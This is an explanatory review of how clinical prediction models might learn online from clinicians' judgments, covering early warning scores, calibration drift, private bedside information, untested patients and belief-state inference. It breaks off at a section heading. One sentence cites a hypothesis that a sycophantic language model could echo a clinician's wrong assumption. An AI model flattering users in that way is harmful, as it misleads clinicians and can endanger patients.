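# Online learning from clinician judgments: how a predictive model and a medical expert might reach shared knowledge

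## The clinician, the model and the patient's unseen condition

A clinical prediction model is an equation or program that estimates the chance that a patient has a disease or will suffer some event, such as a heart attack in the next ten years or a collapse on the ward in the next day. Developers usually fit such a model once, to old records, and then leave it unchanged. In online learning, the model instead updates after each case or small batch of cases. These updates can use clinician judgments, meaning the estimates, diagnoses, corrections and treatment decisions of the health professionals who use the model. Those professionals also learn from the model, because they read its output before they decide.

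Complete systems of this kind are still mostly proposals. Researchers have studied parts of them in hospitals and laboratories, and have used simulations and theorems to work out how a complete system might behave.

### Once around the loop

Suppose a 66-year-old man is on a medical ward, two days after being admitted with pneumonia. The hospital uses eCARTv5, an early warning score for ward patients. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, built it from the records of 901,491 admissions. The score combines 97 inputs, including vital signs, laboratory results and some nursing entries, into a number from 0 to 100 that rises with the chance of death on the ward or transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. The man's breathing has quickened overnight, and breathing rate counts for more in the score than any other input. By morning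 his score is 97, the threshold for high risk. When Churpek and colleagues tested the score on 1.77 million past admissions, 14.2% of readings at or above that threshold came before a death or a transfer. A score of 97 therefore gives the doctor good reason to examine the man, but not to assume that he will die or need intensive care.

At the bedside, the man is paler than yesterday, and the nurse reports that his blood pressure was slow to recover after she turned him. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) gives both as examples of changes that nurses can see but the electronic record may miss. Here they are private information, available to the doctor but not to the model. The doctor moves the man to intensive care, where he recovers. If the hospital later retrains the model on its own records,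 his case will be recorded as a deterioration and the score of 97 as a correct warning, even though nobody can know whether he would have collapsed on the ward.

That retraining is the imagined part of the story. With it in place, the loop has six steps:

1. Observation. Vital signs, test results and notes reach the record. Clinicians have already shaped the record at this point, because they choose the tests. Churpek and colleagues note that staff tend to order lactate and blood gas tests only for patients who are actively getting worse.
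2. Prediction. The model turns the record into a probability.
3. Judgment. The clinician weighs that probability together with the examination and forms an estimate. Here influence flows from model to clinician.
4. Treatment. The clinician acts or waits, and either choice can change what happens to the patient.
5. Record. Staff enter the decision, the diagnosis and, later on, the outcome.
6. Update. An engineer or an automatic procedure adjusts the model to fit the new entries. Here influence flows from clinician to model, and the next patient gets a score from a slightly different model.

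A randomized trial gives some idea of how strong the influence at step 3 can be. CONCERN is a warning system that shows the care team a green, yellow or red icon for each patient, updated hourly. Rossetti and colleagues compared 37 hospital units that displayed the icon with 37 that did not, over 60,893 hospital stays. Patients in the units with the icon had a 35.6% lower risk of dying in the hospital and a 24.9% higher risk of an unanticipated transfer to intensive care. The researchers regard early transfer as a chance to treat patients in time, so the additional transfers may well help explain the lower risk of death.

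CONCERN also depends heavily on clinicians for its inputs. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes how the system picks up nurses' worry from their charting. It uses how often and at what hours nurses take measurements, but not the measured values, and also whether they withhold a scheduled drug. The developers trained the trial's version on 217,166 hospital stays from 2015 to 2019, before the trial began, and counted transfer to intensive care as one form of deterioration. If someone retrained CONCERN on the trial's own records, the extra transfers would be counted as extra deterioration, even though the icon had helped to cause them and they had probably been good for the patients. The trial did not test this, but it follows from how the training works.

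### Condition, record and estimate

The ground truth is the actual condition of the man with pneumonia that morning and what later happened to him, whether or not anyone recorded them correctly. The model works with a latent state, its representation of the patient's underlying condition, which is inferred from observations rather than observed directly. *Medical world models* (2026) lists the data used for such inferences, including images, physiological waveforms, written reports and molecular measurements. The result is often a set of probabilities, such as 60% for worsening pneumonia, 30% for fluid on the lungs and 10% for a clot.

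*PatientWM* (2026), which presents a model of how patients change over time, defines the latent state as separate from the patient's actual condition, though the two are easily confused. It treats the record as evidence about the patient, and the model infers the latent state from that record. This state only has to be useful for prediction and is not claimed to represent the patient's true physiology.

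Checking a prediction requires a verified outcome, meaning a record of the ground truth that comes from neither the model nor the clinician it advised. A biopsy report would qualify if the pathologist had seen neither the score nor the treating doctor's diagnosis. A transfer to intensive care is not a verified outcome, because a clinician decides on it, perhaps after seeing the score. Yet transfers make up most of the outcome events for eCARTv5. When Churpek and colleagues tested the score as it ran in hospitals, the 205,946 admissions included 6,143 transfers from ward to intensive care and 2,373 deaths. The researchers also could not tell planned transfers from unplanned ones. Death is a firmer outcome because recording it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, though treatment prompted by the score may determine whether the patient dies.

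A model is calibrated if events it gives a 30% probability happen about 30% of the time. In the same live test, eCARTv5's predicted rates closely matched the observed rates at lower scores but were too low at higher scores. The events were deaths and transfers to intensive care, and doctors decide on the transfers. A model could be perfectly calibrated in predicting which patients doctors will transfer and still be a poor guide to which patients need intensive care.

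### How often a model learns

Suppose that a model gives a 30% risk to patients who look, on paper, like the man on the ward. A fixed model will give the next such patient 30%, and the one after that, for as long as the hospital uses it. Under periodic retraining the figure stays at 30% until the next scheduled revision. Case-by-case learning moves it after every patient. A very simple rule for doing so is:

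new estimate = old estimate + α × (y − old estimate)

Here y is 1 if the record shows a deterioration and 0 if it does not, and α sets how far a single case can move the model's estimate. With α at 0.01, one recorded deterioration raises the estimate from 30% to 30.7%, and one uneventful stay lowers it to 29.7%. Older cases count for less under this rule, so a patient from a hundred cases back has about 37% of the weight of the latest one. Real models adjust many numbers at once, but the choice of α is similar. A large α makes the model respond quickly to change, but also makes it respond more to noise.

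All of this concerns how the model changes from patient to patient. People sometimes also call a fixed model "dynamic" because its output for the same patient can change every hour as new readings arrive.

The usual argument for updating a model is that a fixed one becomes less accurate over time. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, call this problem calibration drift, in which predicted rates diverge from observed ones as patients, treatments and policies change. Their main example is EuroSCORE, a risk model for heart surgery. It became outdated as surgical results quickly improved, yet its successor took some 13 years to appear. QRISK, a model of cardiovascular risk, is now updated every year, which helps, but even a newly released model can be out of date. If an outcome grows steadily more common over five years of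 data collection, a standard model reflects how common it was in the middle of that period, two and a half years before collection ended.

Jenkins and colleagues propose a learning prediction system that continuously monitors its own accuracy and uses the results to help determine when and how the model should change. In the fullest version, the model also updates continually. One method they describe is Bayesian: the estimates from past data serve as the starting point, and each new batch of data shifts them. Another gives more weight to recent cases and gradually less to old ones, as in the rule above. Testing such a model is awkward because each version lasts only until the next update, so the system as a whole needs validating rather than any single version. They suggest prequential testing, in which each new patient's outcome is used first to check the prediction already made for that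 patient and then to update the model.

They acknowledge that nobody has settled how fast to discount old data or when to add a new input, and that a patient whose health has not changed may get a different risk next month because the model has changed. Adding an input can also disadvantage some patients in less obvious ways. Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026), in *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, used 78,475 emergency visits to study the effect of adding laboratory results to a model built without them. The new model caught more patients overall, but patients without laboratory results moved down the alert lists. A list of the 20% of patients most likely to need admission included 4.2% of the admitted patients without results, compared with 18.8% when the researchers retrained the model on its old inputs. Data from a second hospital showed much the same pattern.

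In practice, most models stay fixed. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, reviewed 56 models that had reached clinical use and found that developers had updated 13% of them afterwards, mostly by recalibrating them or dropping inputs. US regulation also favours fixed models. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the Food and Drug Administration evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. Since 2019 the agency has been developing an alternative in which manufacturers set out their planned changes in advance, but Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use it.

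### Where the idea came from

The learning prediction system uses patient outcomes as its y. Outcomes can be slow to arrive, and some are never recorded, whereas a clinician's opinion is available within minutes. The idea of learning from that opinion has a separate history.

Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces the general ambition to J.C.R. Licklider, who wrote in 1960 of a "man-computer symbiosis" in which a person would think with a computer as with a colleague. The medical version took shape in the 2010s. Holzinger (2016), in *Interactive machine learning for health informatics*, defined interactive machine learning as algorithms that improve how they learn by interacting with other agents, who may be human. He argued for involving doctors because they can often diagnose very reliably without being able to state the rules they follow. Programmers can't write such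 rules into a program, but the program might learn them from the doctors' answers. Holzinger also acknowledged that there was little quantitative evidence that this worked. Experiments with human participants are hard to repeat because participants, unlike data or code, can't be copied.

That same year *A tamper-proof audit and control system for the doctor in the loop* described the doctor's knowledge going into the system and the system's findings going back to the doctor. The flow from system to doctor developed faster. In 2020 *The Next Generation of Medical Decision Support* observed that explanations still ran mostly one way, from the AI to the human. Calls to balance this have multiplied since. The van der Schaar Lab's *Forging Human-Machine Partnerships* calls for a "reciprocal relationship" in which models explain themselves to clinicians and also learn from and about them. *Closing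 the loop* (2026) proposes that when a clinician confirms, dismisses or annotates a drug interaction warning, the system should learn from the response. *Transforming clinical reasoning* (2026) goes further and proposes that the clinician and the AI each develop an understanding of how the other reasons. These are research agendas, and none shows that the loop works.

*Assessment of dysplasia in bone marrow smear with convolutional neural network* describes a small project from 2020 that did repeat a version of this loop. The team trained an image classifier on doctors' labels and noticed that some of the classifier's apparent errors were cells the doctors had mislabeled. So the team gave the doctors a list of the images where the classifier disagreed with the labels, along with the classifier's output. The doctors corrected the labels they now thought wrong, the engineers adjusted and retrained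 the classifier, and the process began again. It converged after five rounds over a few months.

Both sides probably improved, but the list included only cases where they disagreed. If a doctor had mislabeled a cell and the classifier had reproduced the mistake, nobody had a reason to look at that image again. The doctors could also see the classifier's output as they reconsidered, so a label could change because the doctor saw the cell better or because the output was persuasive. On a ward, the stakes are higher and the answer is harder to check. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* raises the hypothesis that a clinician's wrong assumption could shape a model's answer, which would then seem to confirm the assumption. A model and a clinician who keep learning from each other may well come to agree, but it is unclear whether they would agree on what is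 wrong with the patient, or how anyone could tell.

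## What a clinician's judgment tells a model

When the doctor moved the man with pneumonia to intensive care, the hospital recorded one piece of data, the transfer. The doctor could have expressed the same opinion by putting the risk of collapse at 60%, diagnosing worsening pneumonia, or marking the warning score as too low. Feeding all of these to a model simply as "expert labels" would ignore that they carry different amounts of information about the patient, and that habit, cost, hospital rules and the fear of missing something affect some of them much more than others.

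### Four kinds of judgment

A stated probability is the most informative kind of judgment because it includes the clinician's degree of confidence, but it is also the rarest. Lee (2020), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Better Than Human Clinicians in Predicting Patient Outcomes?*, points out that clinicians outside medical imaging seldom write down predictions, and that collecting them on a large scale would add to their workload. The answer options can also limit how much an estimate conveys. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, used estimates from experts who had read summaries of cardiac arrest cases and chosen one of seven categories, from no chance of recovery to more likely than not. Someone who thought recovery 60% likely and someone who thought it 95% likely would presumably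 have chosen the same category. Clinicians also differ in what they mean by a number. If a doctor gives patients a 60% chance of deteriorating and only 40% of them do, a model can learn to lower the figure, but only if it has verified outcomes to compare it against.

A recorded diagnosis doesn't show how confident the doctor was. "Pneumonia" in the notes could mean the doctor was 55% sure or 99% sure, and the doctor may have entered it partly because a prescription or a bill requires a diagnosis. But medical records contain many diagnoses that a model can learn from. *Artificial intelligence-based diagnostic decision support for primary care of older adults* describes models that learned to reproduce the diagnoses and orders clinicians had entered, with no expert panel to settle which were right. In a blinded comparison, clinicians rated the models' diagnoses about as highly as the original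 ones. That is a good result for a model meant to behave like a typical clinician, but such a model will also learn to overlook the conditions that typical clinicians overlook.

A correction is a response to something the model has already produced, such as lowering a risk estimate or dismissing an alert. It is imperfect evidence of an error, because people's willingness to correct a model varies for reasons unrelated to the patient. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025), which concerns judges, proposes that people follow predictions less as they see more wrong ones, and as the share of cases flagged high-risk grows and strains their capacity. These are assumptions drawn from psychology and related fields, not measurements on a ward, but after a night of false alarms a nurse might plausibly dismiss an alert that she would have acted on the evening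 before. A missing correction is even harder to interpret, since it could mean that the clinician agreed or that nobody looked.

Actions, such as ordering a test or admitting a patient, are plentiful, but they depend on both the clinician's estimate of the risk and how bad each kind of mistake would be. If missing a sick patient is five times as bad as treating a healthy one, the best policy is to treat anyone whose risk exceeds 1/(1 + 5), or about 17%. A doctor who thinks the risk is 20% and one who thinks it is 90% will both treat, and the record will look the same. The threshold also falls when doctors fear missing something and rises when beds are short. In *Learning Decision Thresholds for Risk-Stratification Models from Aggregate Clinician Behavior*, Patel, Steinberg and colleagues (2021) use clinicians' overall behavior to learn the threshold itself.

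What clinicians do can differ greatly from what they believe. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) studied 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. Doctors admitted 86% of them, but only about 42% went on to need urgent treatment, die or return to the hospital within 30 days. A model that treated each admission as a prediction of harm would greatly overestimate the danger. Sometimes an action involves hardly any judgment. *Changes in vital signs of hospitalized patients may not identify the need* (Sebat, Sebat and colleagues, 2026) describes a Californian hospital where staff had to call the rapid response team once a patient showed two or more of eight listed signs, so a call there may reflect the rule more than anyone's worry.

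### Private information

A judgment is most useful to a model when it reflects something the model has no other way to learn. Alur and colleagues write the outcome as:

Y = f(X, U) + noise

X is the recorded data available to the model, and U is the clinician's private information. The clinician's judgment depends on X, U and its own noise, from sources such as tiredness or mood. The judgment can add to the record only if U affects both the outcome and the judgment. The model gains nothing if the clinician notices something irrelevant or misses something important.

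Sebat and colleagues tested how well bedside observations predict death, using forms that rapid response nurses had filled in on arriving to see 4,581 patients, 224 of whom died within 24 hours. Eight observations that need no equipment, including cold skin, jaundice, labored breathing and a fingertip slow to regain its color after pressure, predicted these deaths better than NEWS, a standard score built mainly from vital signs. The area under the curve (AUC) was 0.790 for the observations and 0.704 for NEWS. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher score than a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Of the 520 patients with none of four key signs, two died within a day, compared with 116 of the 857 who had at least two.

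The comparison probably favors the bedside observations. The researchers chose the observations' weights to fit these same patients, whereas the weights in NEWS were fixed in advance, and 93% of the patients already had a raised NEWS. Two of the eight observations, altered mental status and supplemental oxygen, also count toward NEWS. The observations were also no longer private once nurses had entered them on a form, so some private information could become ordinary data if hospitals asked for it.

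For what remains private, the arithmetic is easiest in odds, the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. Suppose that 20% of patients like the man with pneumonia deteriorate. The model's reading of his record multiplies the odds by 3. At the bedside, the doctor finds something twice as common in patients who will deteriorate as in those who won't, which multiplies the odds by 2:

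| Evidence so far | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Patients like him in general | 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25 | 20% |
| With the model's reading of the record | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |
| With the bedside finding | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 | 60% |

The last step assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent given the patient's condition. Among patients who will deteriorate, those with a worrying record must be no more likely than the others to show the bedside finding, and the same must hold among patients who will not.

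This can easily fail on a ward. Suppose the finding worried the nurse, who then measured his blood pressure more often, and the model uses measurement frequency as an input. The 43% then already reflects part of the finding. If the rest of the finding multiplies the odds by only 1.2, the right answer is 47%, and 60% is too high because it counts part of the evidence twice.

### Testing whether clinicians know more than the record

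Alur and colleagues show why we can't find out whether doctors have useful private information by checking whether they outperform the model. A doctor might handle laboratory results crudely, and so be less accurate than the model overall, but still notice something vital in conversation that the model could never learn from its inputs.

For example, among their bleeding patients, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine facts such as hemoglobin and pulse, did at least as well as the doctors by most measures. Admitting everyone with a score above 1 would have been the right decision for 60% of patients, compared with 55% for the doctors' decisions. Those admitted would have included 98% of the patients who came to harm, compared with 99% under the doctors' decisions.

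The researchers therefore tested for private information directly. They paired patients who were identical on all nine inputs and swapped the doctors' decisions within randomly chosen pairs. If doctors know nothing beyond the nine inputs, swapping should not make the decisions worse on average. A swap affects accuracy only when the doctors admitted just one of the two patients and just one came to harm. This was true of 44 of the 1,000 pairs, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the patient who came to harm. A result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in a thousand tries.

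This is good evidence that the doctors used information outside the score. It may have been something ordinary, such as whether the patient took blood thinners, which the score ignores but a fuller model might include. The result may also partly reflect how the study defined harm. Urgent treatment in the hospital counted as harm, and only admitted patients could receive it. The researchers argue that this problem is limited, because specialists rather than the emergency doctors usually decided on the treatment, and because returns to the hospital also counted. But they acknowledge that the test does not account for decisions that affect outcomes.

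Clinicians may have more private information about some patients than others. In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur et al. (2024) looked for groups of cases in which human judgment could improve an algorithm's predictions, even when the algorithm was better on average. In an X-ray task, such cases made up nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify them in advance.

A clinician's opinion can improve a model's prediction without changing the decision. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) proved in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that consulting a human improves a decision only if some possible answer would change the action. They then compared a chest X-ray model with five radiologists on 500 images. For each radiologist, they took the majority view of the other four as the correct answer. When the threshold for acting was 50%, the cases where a radiologist's opinion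 improved the prediction more also tended to be those where it improved the decision more. But when the threshold was 83%, the radiologist's opinion had no estimated effect on the best action in 97% of even the cases where radiologist and model disagreed most.

In the pneumonia example, raising the probability from 43% to 60% changes the treatment decision if the threshold is 50%, but not if it is 17%. With a threshold of 17%, the doctor would treat the man with or without the bedside finding, so a model that learns from actions would get no information about the finding. If the doctor stated a probability, the model could still learn from the finding, even though it made no difference to this patient's care.

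### Asking for an adjustment

To give a figure of 60%, a doctor has to weigh the whole case, including vital signs and test results that the model may handle more consistently. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* proposes instead asking people how much to adjust the algorithm's forecast to account for information it doesn't use. In the pneumonia example, the doctor would suggest raising the estimate by 17 percentage points, or doubling the odds.

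People weigh information inconsistently, so a full forecast includes random error in how they use data the algorithm already has. Using simplified mathematical models, the paper proves that asking for the adjustment therefore gives more accurate predictions than asking for a full forecast. The advantage grows with people's random error in using the shared data, shrinks with their random error in using their private information, and disappears if they are perfectly consistent. Experiments supported these predictions, but the participants were students and online workers, so it is unclear how well the method would work on a busy ward.

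Adjustments can mislead a model if people make them by habit. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* hypothesizes that people average their own prediction with the algorithm's, giving the algorithm the same weight whether or not they have information it lacks. Suppose a doctor with no such information would have guessed 30%, and she always weights the two predictions equally. If the algorithm predicts 43%, she answers 36.5%. A model that learned from her correction would lower its estimate for no good reason. If she did have an important finding, averaging would understate its effect.

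### Experts who make the same mistakes

Asking several clinicians helps most when their errors differ. Five radiologists who independently see no tumor provide strong evidence that there is none. If they all trained in the same department and tend to miss the same faint shadows, the fifth opinion adds little to the first. For averages of numerical estimates, when all the experts are equally accurate, there is a standard formula for how many independent experts a group of n is worth:

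n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two experts' errors. When ρ is 0.5, five experts are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred are equivalent to just under two.

*Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, Boyd and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that learns such correlations case by case. For each image, it represents every expert's leaning as a hidden set of probabilities and estimates how these vary together across the experts and with the output of an image classifier. It then selects the expert whose vote should reduce the remaining uncertainty most, which is rarely someone who nearly always votes like a colleague who has already answered. It stops when the estimated chance of error is low enough.

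In four image classification tasks, two of them medical, the method predicted the experts' consensus without error, using fewer votes on average than the two methods it was compared with. Kelly and colleagues treat the most common vote as the truth because they aim to avoid asking every expert. If most of the panel misses a tumor, the method is therefore counted as correct when it predicts "no tumor".

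### Reading clinicians' suspicions back to them

A model may learn from clinicians' judgments even when nobody asks clinicians for their opinions. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model could predict patients' risk from clinicians' actions. It used billing records from 42.9 million admissions to 973 US hospitals between 2013 and 2018. The records listed what staff had ordered and done on the first day, such as blood tests, scans and drugs, but not the test results. Together with basic facts about the patient and the admission, they provided about 120 inputs per patient.

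The researchers compared their results with published models that had used full medical records, with about 217,000 inputs per patient:

| Outcome | AUC from billing data | AUC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in the hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Stay of a week or more | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

For example, doctors order troponin, a blood test for heart damage, when they suspect a heart attack, so a model can learn that patients who get the test are more likely to be having one. Its prediction will often be right, but the doctor who ordered the test already suspected a heart attack. If the test comes back normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack while the model still wrongly shows a high risk because the test was ordered.

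Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues conclude that current models draw much of their accuracy from clinicians' thinking. Their results make this plausible but don't quite prove it, because two models can reach similar accuracy in different ways, and the full-record models were trained on different patients from just two hospitals. There is better support for their practical recommendation that a model meant to guide individual decisions should first outperform one given only what clinicians have done.

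More recent work suggests that these traces of suspicion can be useful in their own right. *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features* (Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues, 2026) used data from 63,285 intensive care admissions to predict death or cardiac arrest 12 hours ahead. Only 12% of the alarms from a simple vital-sign score were correct, compared with 19% for a model that used only how often nurses recorded observations and 26% for a model that combined both kinds of data. The combined model also caught 28% of the patients who deteriorated, compared with 24% for the vital-sign score.

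Some of that gain may come from the study's design. The vital-sign score used a fixed cutoff, while the researchers fitted the other two models to the data. For survivors, the observations came from shortly before discharge, when nurses may check on patients less often anyway. Still, the result fits the idea behind CONCERN, which passes nurses' worry on to the rest of the care team. A doctor could learn a good deal from seeing a nurse's suspicion, though she gains little from being shown her own.

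A model can also predict the patient's physiology instead of the clinician's next step. *Optimising antibiotic switching via forecasting of patient physiology* does this for patients on intravenous antibiotics, ranking them by physiological criteria for switching to oral ones. The method has not yet been tried in practice, so its effect on care is unknown.

### Patients nobody tested

If a doctor doesn't order a test, the record contains no positive result, and developers often label the patient as healthy. *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (2022) gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Many models use laboratory tests to define sepsis, so an untested patient counts as not having it.

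Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 patients, and 100 in each group have sepsis. Doctors test 80 of the sick patients in one group and 50 in the other. Even if every test is accurate, the record will show rates of 8% and 5%, and a model fitted to it will learn that the second group is at lower risk. Collecting more records of the same kind won't correct the error. The paper cites real differences in testing, including lower rates of colon cancer screening among Black patients and biases in how doctors evaluate women's hearts. A model that underestimates a group's risk could lead doctors to test that group even less.

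Treatment decisions can also hide outcomes, and no later test can reveal them. Of the 2,497 cardiac arrest patients in the study by Shen and colleagues, 1,429 had outcomes that could not show whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Doctors had withdrawn life support from many of them, and others had suffered a second crisis, such as organ failure. If developers record all these patients as not recovering, a model largely learns when doctors stopped treatment in the past.

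For each patient whose treatment had been stopped, Shen and colleagues used estimates from three to five experts, who had reviewed the case and judged the chance of recovery if treatment had continued. They trained a model on these estimates and on the known outcomes of the other patients, then tested it on each group separately. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well could give quite different probabilities for the patients whose treatment had been stopped. Bringing their own model closer to the experts' estimates generally made it less accurate for patients with known outcomes.

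Which of these models is best depends partly on how much one trusts the experts. Their estimates are probably better than assuming that none of these patients could have recovered, but no one can check them against what would have happened. If doctors are generally too pessimistic about some kind of coma, all of a patient's reviewers may share that pessimism, and the patient's actual outcome could not reveal it.

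## Inferring a patient's hidden state from what clinicians do

When the doctor moves the man with pneumonia to intensive care, the model already has an estimate of his condition from two days of readings. Statisticians have a standard rule for revising such an estimate as new readings arrive. The model must also take the doctor's decision into account. That decision is harder to interpret, because the doctor may have seen a very sick patient or may simply be very cautious.

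### Updating a belief about one patient

Suppose that the man can be in only two states, deteriorating or stable. The model's belief state is then just two probabilities that add up to 1. The standard update, which Hüyük, Jarrett and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining by Imitating*, use to describe how doctors revise their own beliefs, is:

b′(s′) ∝ O(z | a, s′) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sign ∝ means that the model computes the right-hand side for each state and then rescales the results to sum to 1. The sign Σ means a sum over every earlier state s.

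| Symbol | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| s, s′ | The patient's state last night and this morning | Deteriorating or stable |
| b, b′ | The belief state last night and this morning | Last night, 20% deteriorating |
| a | The treatment in between | Antibiotics |
| T | The chance of moving from one state to another under that treatment | 60% of deteriorating patients are still deteriorating by morning, and 10% of stable ones have begun to |
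| z | The new observation | Fast breathing |
| O | The chance of that observation in each state | Three times as high if he is deteriorating |

The sum accounts for how his state may have changed overnight. The chance that he is deteriorating this morning is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, the same as before. The fast breathing then triples the odds from 0.25 to 0.75, which raises the estimate to 43%.

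The doctor's decision can enter as one more observation, with a likelihood of its own:

b″(s′) ∝ C(c | s′, h) × b′(s′)

Here c is the doctor's action, h is everything in the record, including any score the doctor has seen, and C is the chance that she would take this action if the patient were in state s′. Suppose that 40% of deteriorating patients with this record look gray at the bedside, compared with 20% of stable ones, and that the doctor transfers all the gray patients and no others. Her decision to transfer the man doubles the odds that he is deteriorating and raises the estimated probability to 60%. A more cautious doctor might also transfer half of the patients who look well. She would then transfer 70% of the deteriorating patients and 60% of the stable ones, and the same decision would raise the estimate only to 47%.

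As with any judgment, a doctor's action adds information beyond the record only if the doctor knows something that isn't in the record. Otherwise C is the same in both states and cancels out.

The transfer has a second role in the next update, where it becomes the treatment, *a*, because intensive care changes what happens to the man. Doctors send sicker patients there, so a model that didn't separate the two roles might wrongly learn that intensive care makes patients worse.

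### Fast inference and slow learning

The two formulas describe fast inference, which revises the belief about one patient, perhaps every hour, and starts afresh with the next. It keeps T, O and C fixed, whereas slow learning changes them and so affects every later patient. In *Inverse Contextual Bandits*, Hüyük, Jarrett and van der Schaar (2021) similarly distinguish human decision-makers' beliefs about which state they are in from their beliefs about how the world works. For example, a doctor can revise her opinion of a patient's lungs in a minute, but may take years to revise her opinion of how pneumonia responds to a drug.

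It is sometimes unclear which of the two a surprise calls for. If the model estimates a patient's risk at 5% and the doctor transfers him anyway, the patient may be unusual, the model may rely too much on normal blood pressure, or the doctor may be more cautious than C predicts. A single case can't show which, so it makes sense to update the slow part in small steps.

Slow learning can also disrupt fast inference. In many modern systems, the belief state is a long list of numbers usable only by the version of the model that produced it. If engineers retrain the model overnight, the numbers stored for patients already on the ward may not work with the new version, which would then have to reprocess each patient's history.

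### A belief state learned from hospital records

The formulas assume that someone has listed the possible states and can estimate T and O for each. For a real hospital patient, with hundreds of possible tests and drugs, nobody can. OICycle, a model from November 2026, learns its own belief state instead. Fartiyal, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *OICycle*, divide each admission into episodes of treatment, meaning prescriptions, and episodes of diagnosis, meaning notes, laboratory tests, cultures and scans. The belief state is a bell-shaped probability distribution over 512 numbers, with a mean and a variance for each. At every episode the model does the following:

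1. It draws a random sample from the previous belief.
2. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, combines this sample with the new observations and the intervention that produced them.
3. A second, smaller network turns the result into the new means and variances.
4. The model draws a sample from this new belief and uses it to predict what staff will do next, how long it will be until the next episode and whether the patient will die in it.

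The researchers define the patient's history as beginning with the clinician's initial assessment. In practice, the model is initialized to a generic state and processes the clinical notes first, so a bedside impression can shape its belief from the start if someone wrote it down.

The data came from MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records, and two related collections of notes and chest X-rays. They covered 72,075 patients, with one admission each and about 5.4 million records. The researchers trained on 70% of the patients and tested on 15%. They compared OICycle with an otherwise identical version that had access only to the current episode:

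| Prediction | Current episode only | With history |
|---|---|---|
| Next interventions (adaptive recall) | 0.253 | 0.347 |
| Time to next episode (macro-F1) | 0.293 | 0.351 |
| Death in next episode (macro-F1) | 0.585 | 0.649 |

If staff went on to order eight kinds of test or drug, adaptive recall is the share of those eight that appear among the model's top eight guesses. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1, penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, and gives rare categories as much weight as common ones. History helped most with interventions that depend on earlier findings. The model predicted laboratory tests best and prescriptions worst.

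These results show that history is useful, but not that OICycle uses it better than a simpler model would, because it was compared only with a version that had no history. OICycle also covers only the fast half of the problem, since the researchers trained it once on old records and it does not keep learning from the clinicians it might advise.

Fartiyal and colleagues warn against treating the learned belief state as the course of the disease, because it may mix changes in the patient with clinicians' habits. The training makes this likely, since one of its main tasks is to predict what staff will do next, and a model could do that fairly well by learning the ward's routines. They found that the belief states separate clearly by whether the intervention was a treatment or a test, and by how far the admission had progressed. Both patterns could reflect hospital workflow as easily as illness.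 The improvement in predicting death is better evidence that the belief state contains information about the patient, although staff also order different things for patients they expect to die.

Results from other studies differ on how much clinicians' actions improve predictions. *PatientWM* predicted seven outcomes that its developers had defined without reference to treatment, such as kidney injury, acidic blood and death. The AUC was 0.80 for the full model, 0.61 without the treatments and 0.55 without the patient's history. In *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024), however, models predicted the future severity of sepsis almost equally well with and without clinicians' actions. One explanation is that clinicians treat similar patients similarly, so their actions add little to what the record already contains. According to the paper, the way researchers fill in missing data may also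 make clinicians look more consistent than they are.

### Severity or threshold

The warning about OICycle applies to any model that learns from what clinicians do. The argument starts from the rule of treating above a threshold, which *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) also uses to evaluate prediction methods. Suppose that doctors follow this rule, using the probability of illness as they see it. In odds, a doctor treats when

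odds of illness ÷ threshold odds ≥ 1

If a doctor's odds that a patient is ill and the odds above which the doctor treats both double, the decision stays the same. For example, a doctor who puts the probability of illness at 33% and treats above 20% makes the same decision as one who puts it at 50% and treats above 33%. A model that sees only the decisions can at best learn the ratio of the two odds. More decisions of the same kind won't help, because both explanations fit them equally well.

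Suppose two hospitals, North and South, each admit 1,000 pneumonia patients with similar records. North transfers 300 to intensive care and South transfers 150. Both hospitals may transfer patients whose risk is above 30%, with North having more of them because its patients are sicker in ways the records don't show. In that case, the model should give North's patients a higher risk than South's. But the patients may instead be equally sick, with North transferring those above 20% risk and South those above 40%. The model should then give both groups the same risk, because raising it only for North would leave equally sick patients at South with scores that are too low.

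### Data that could separate them

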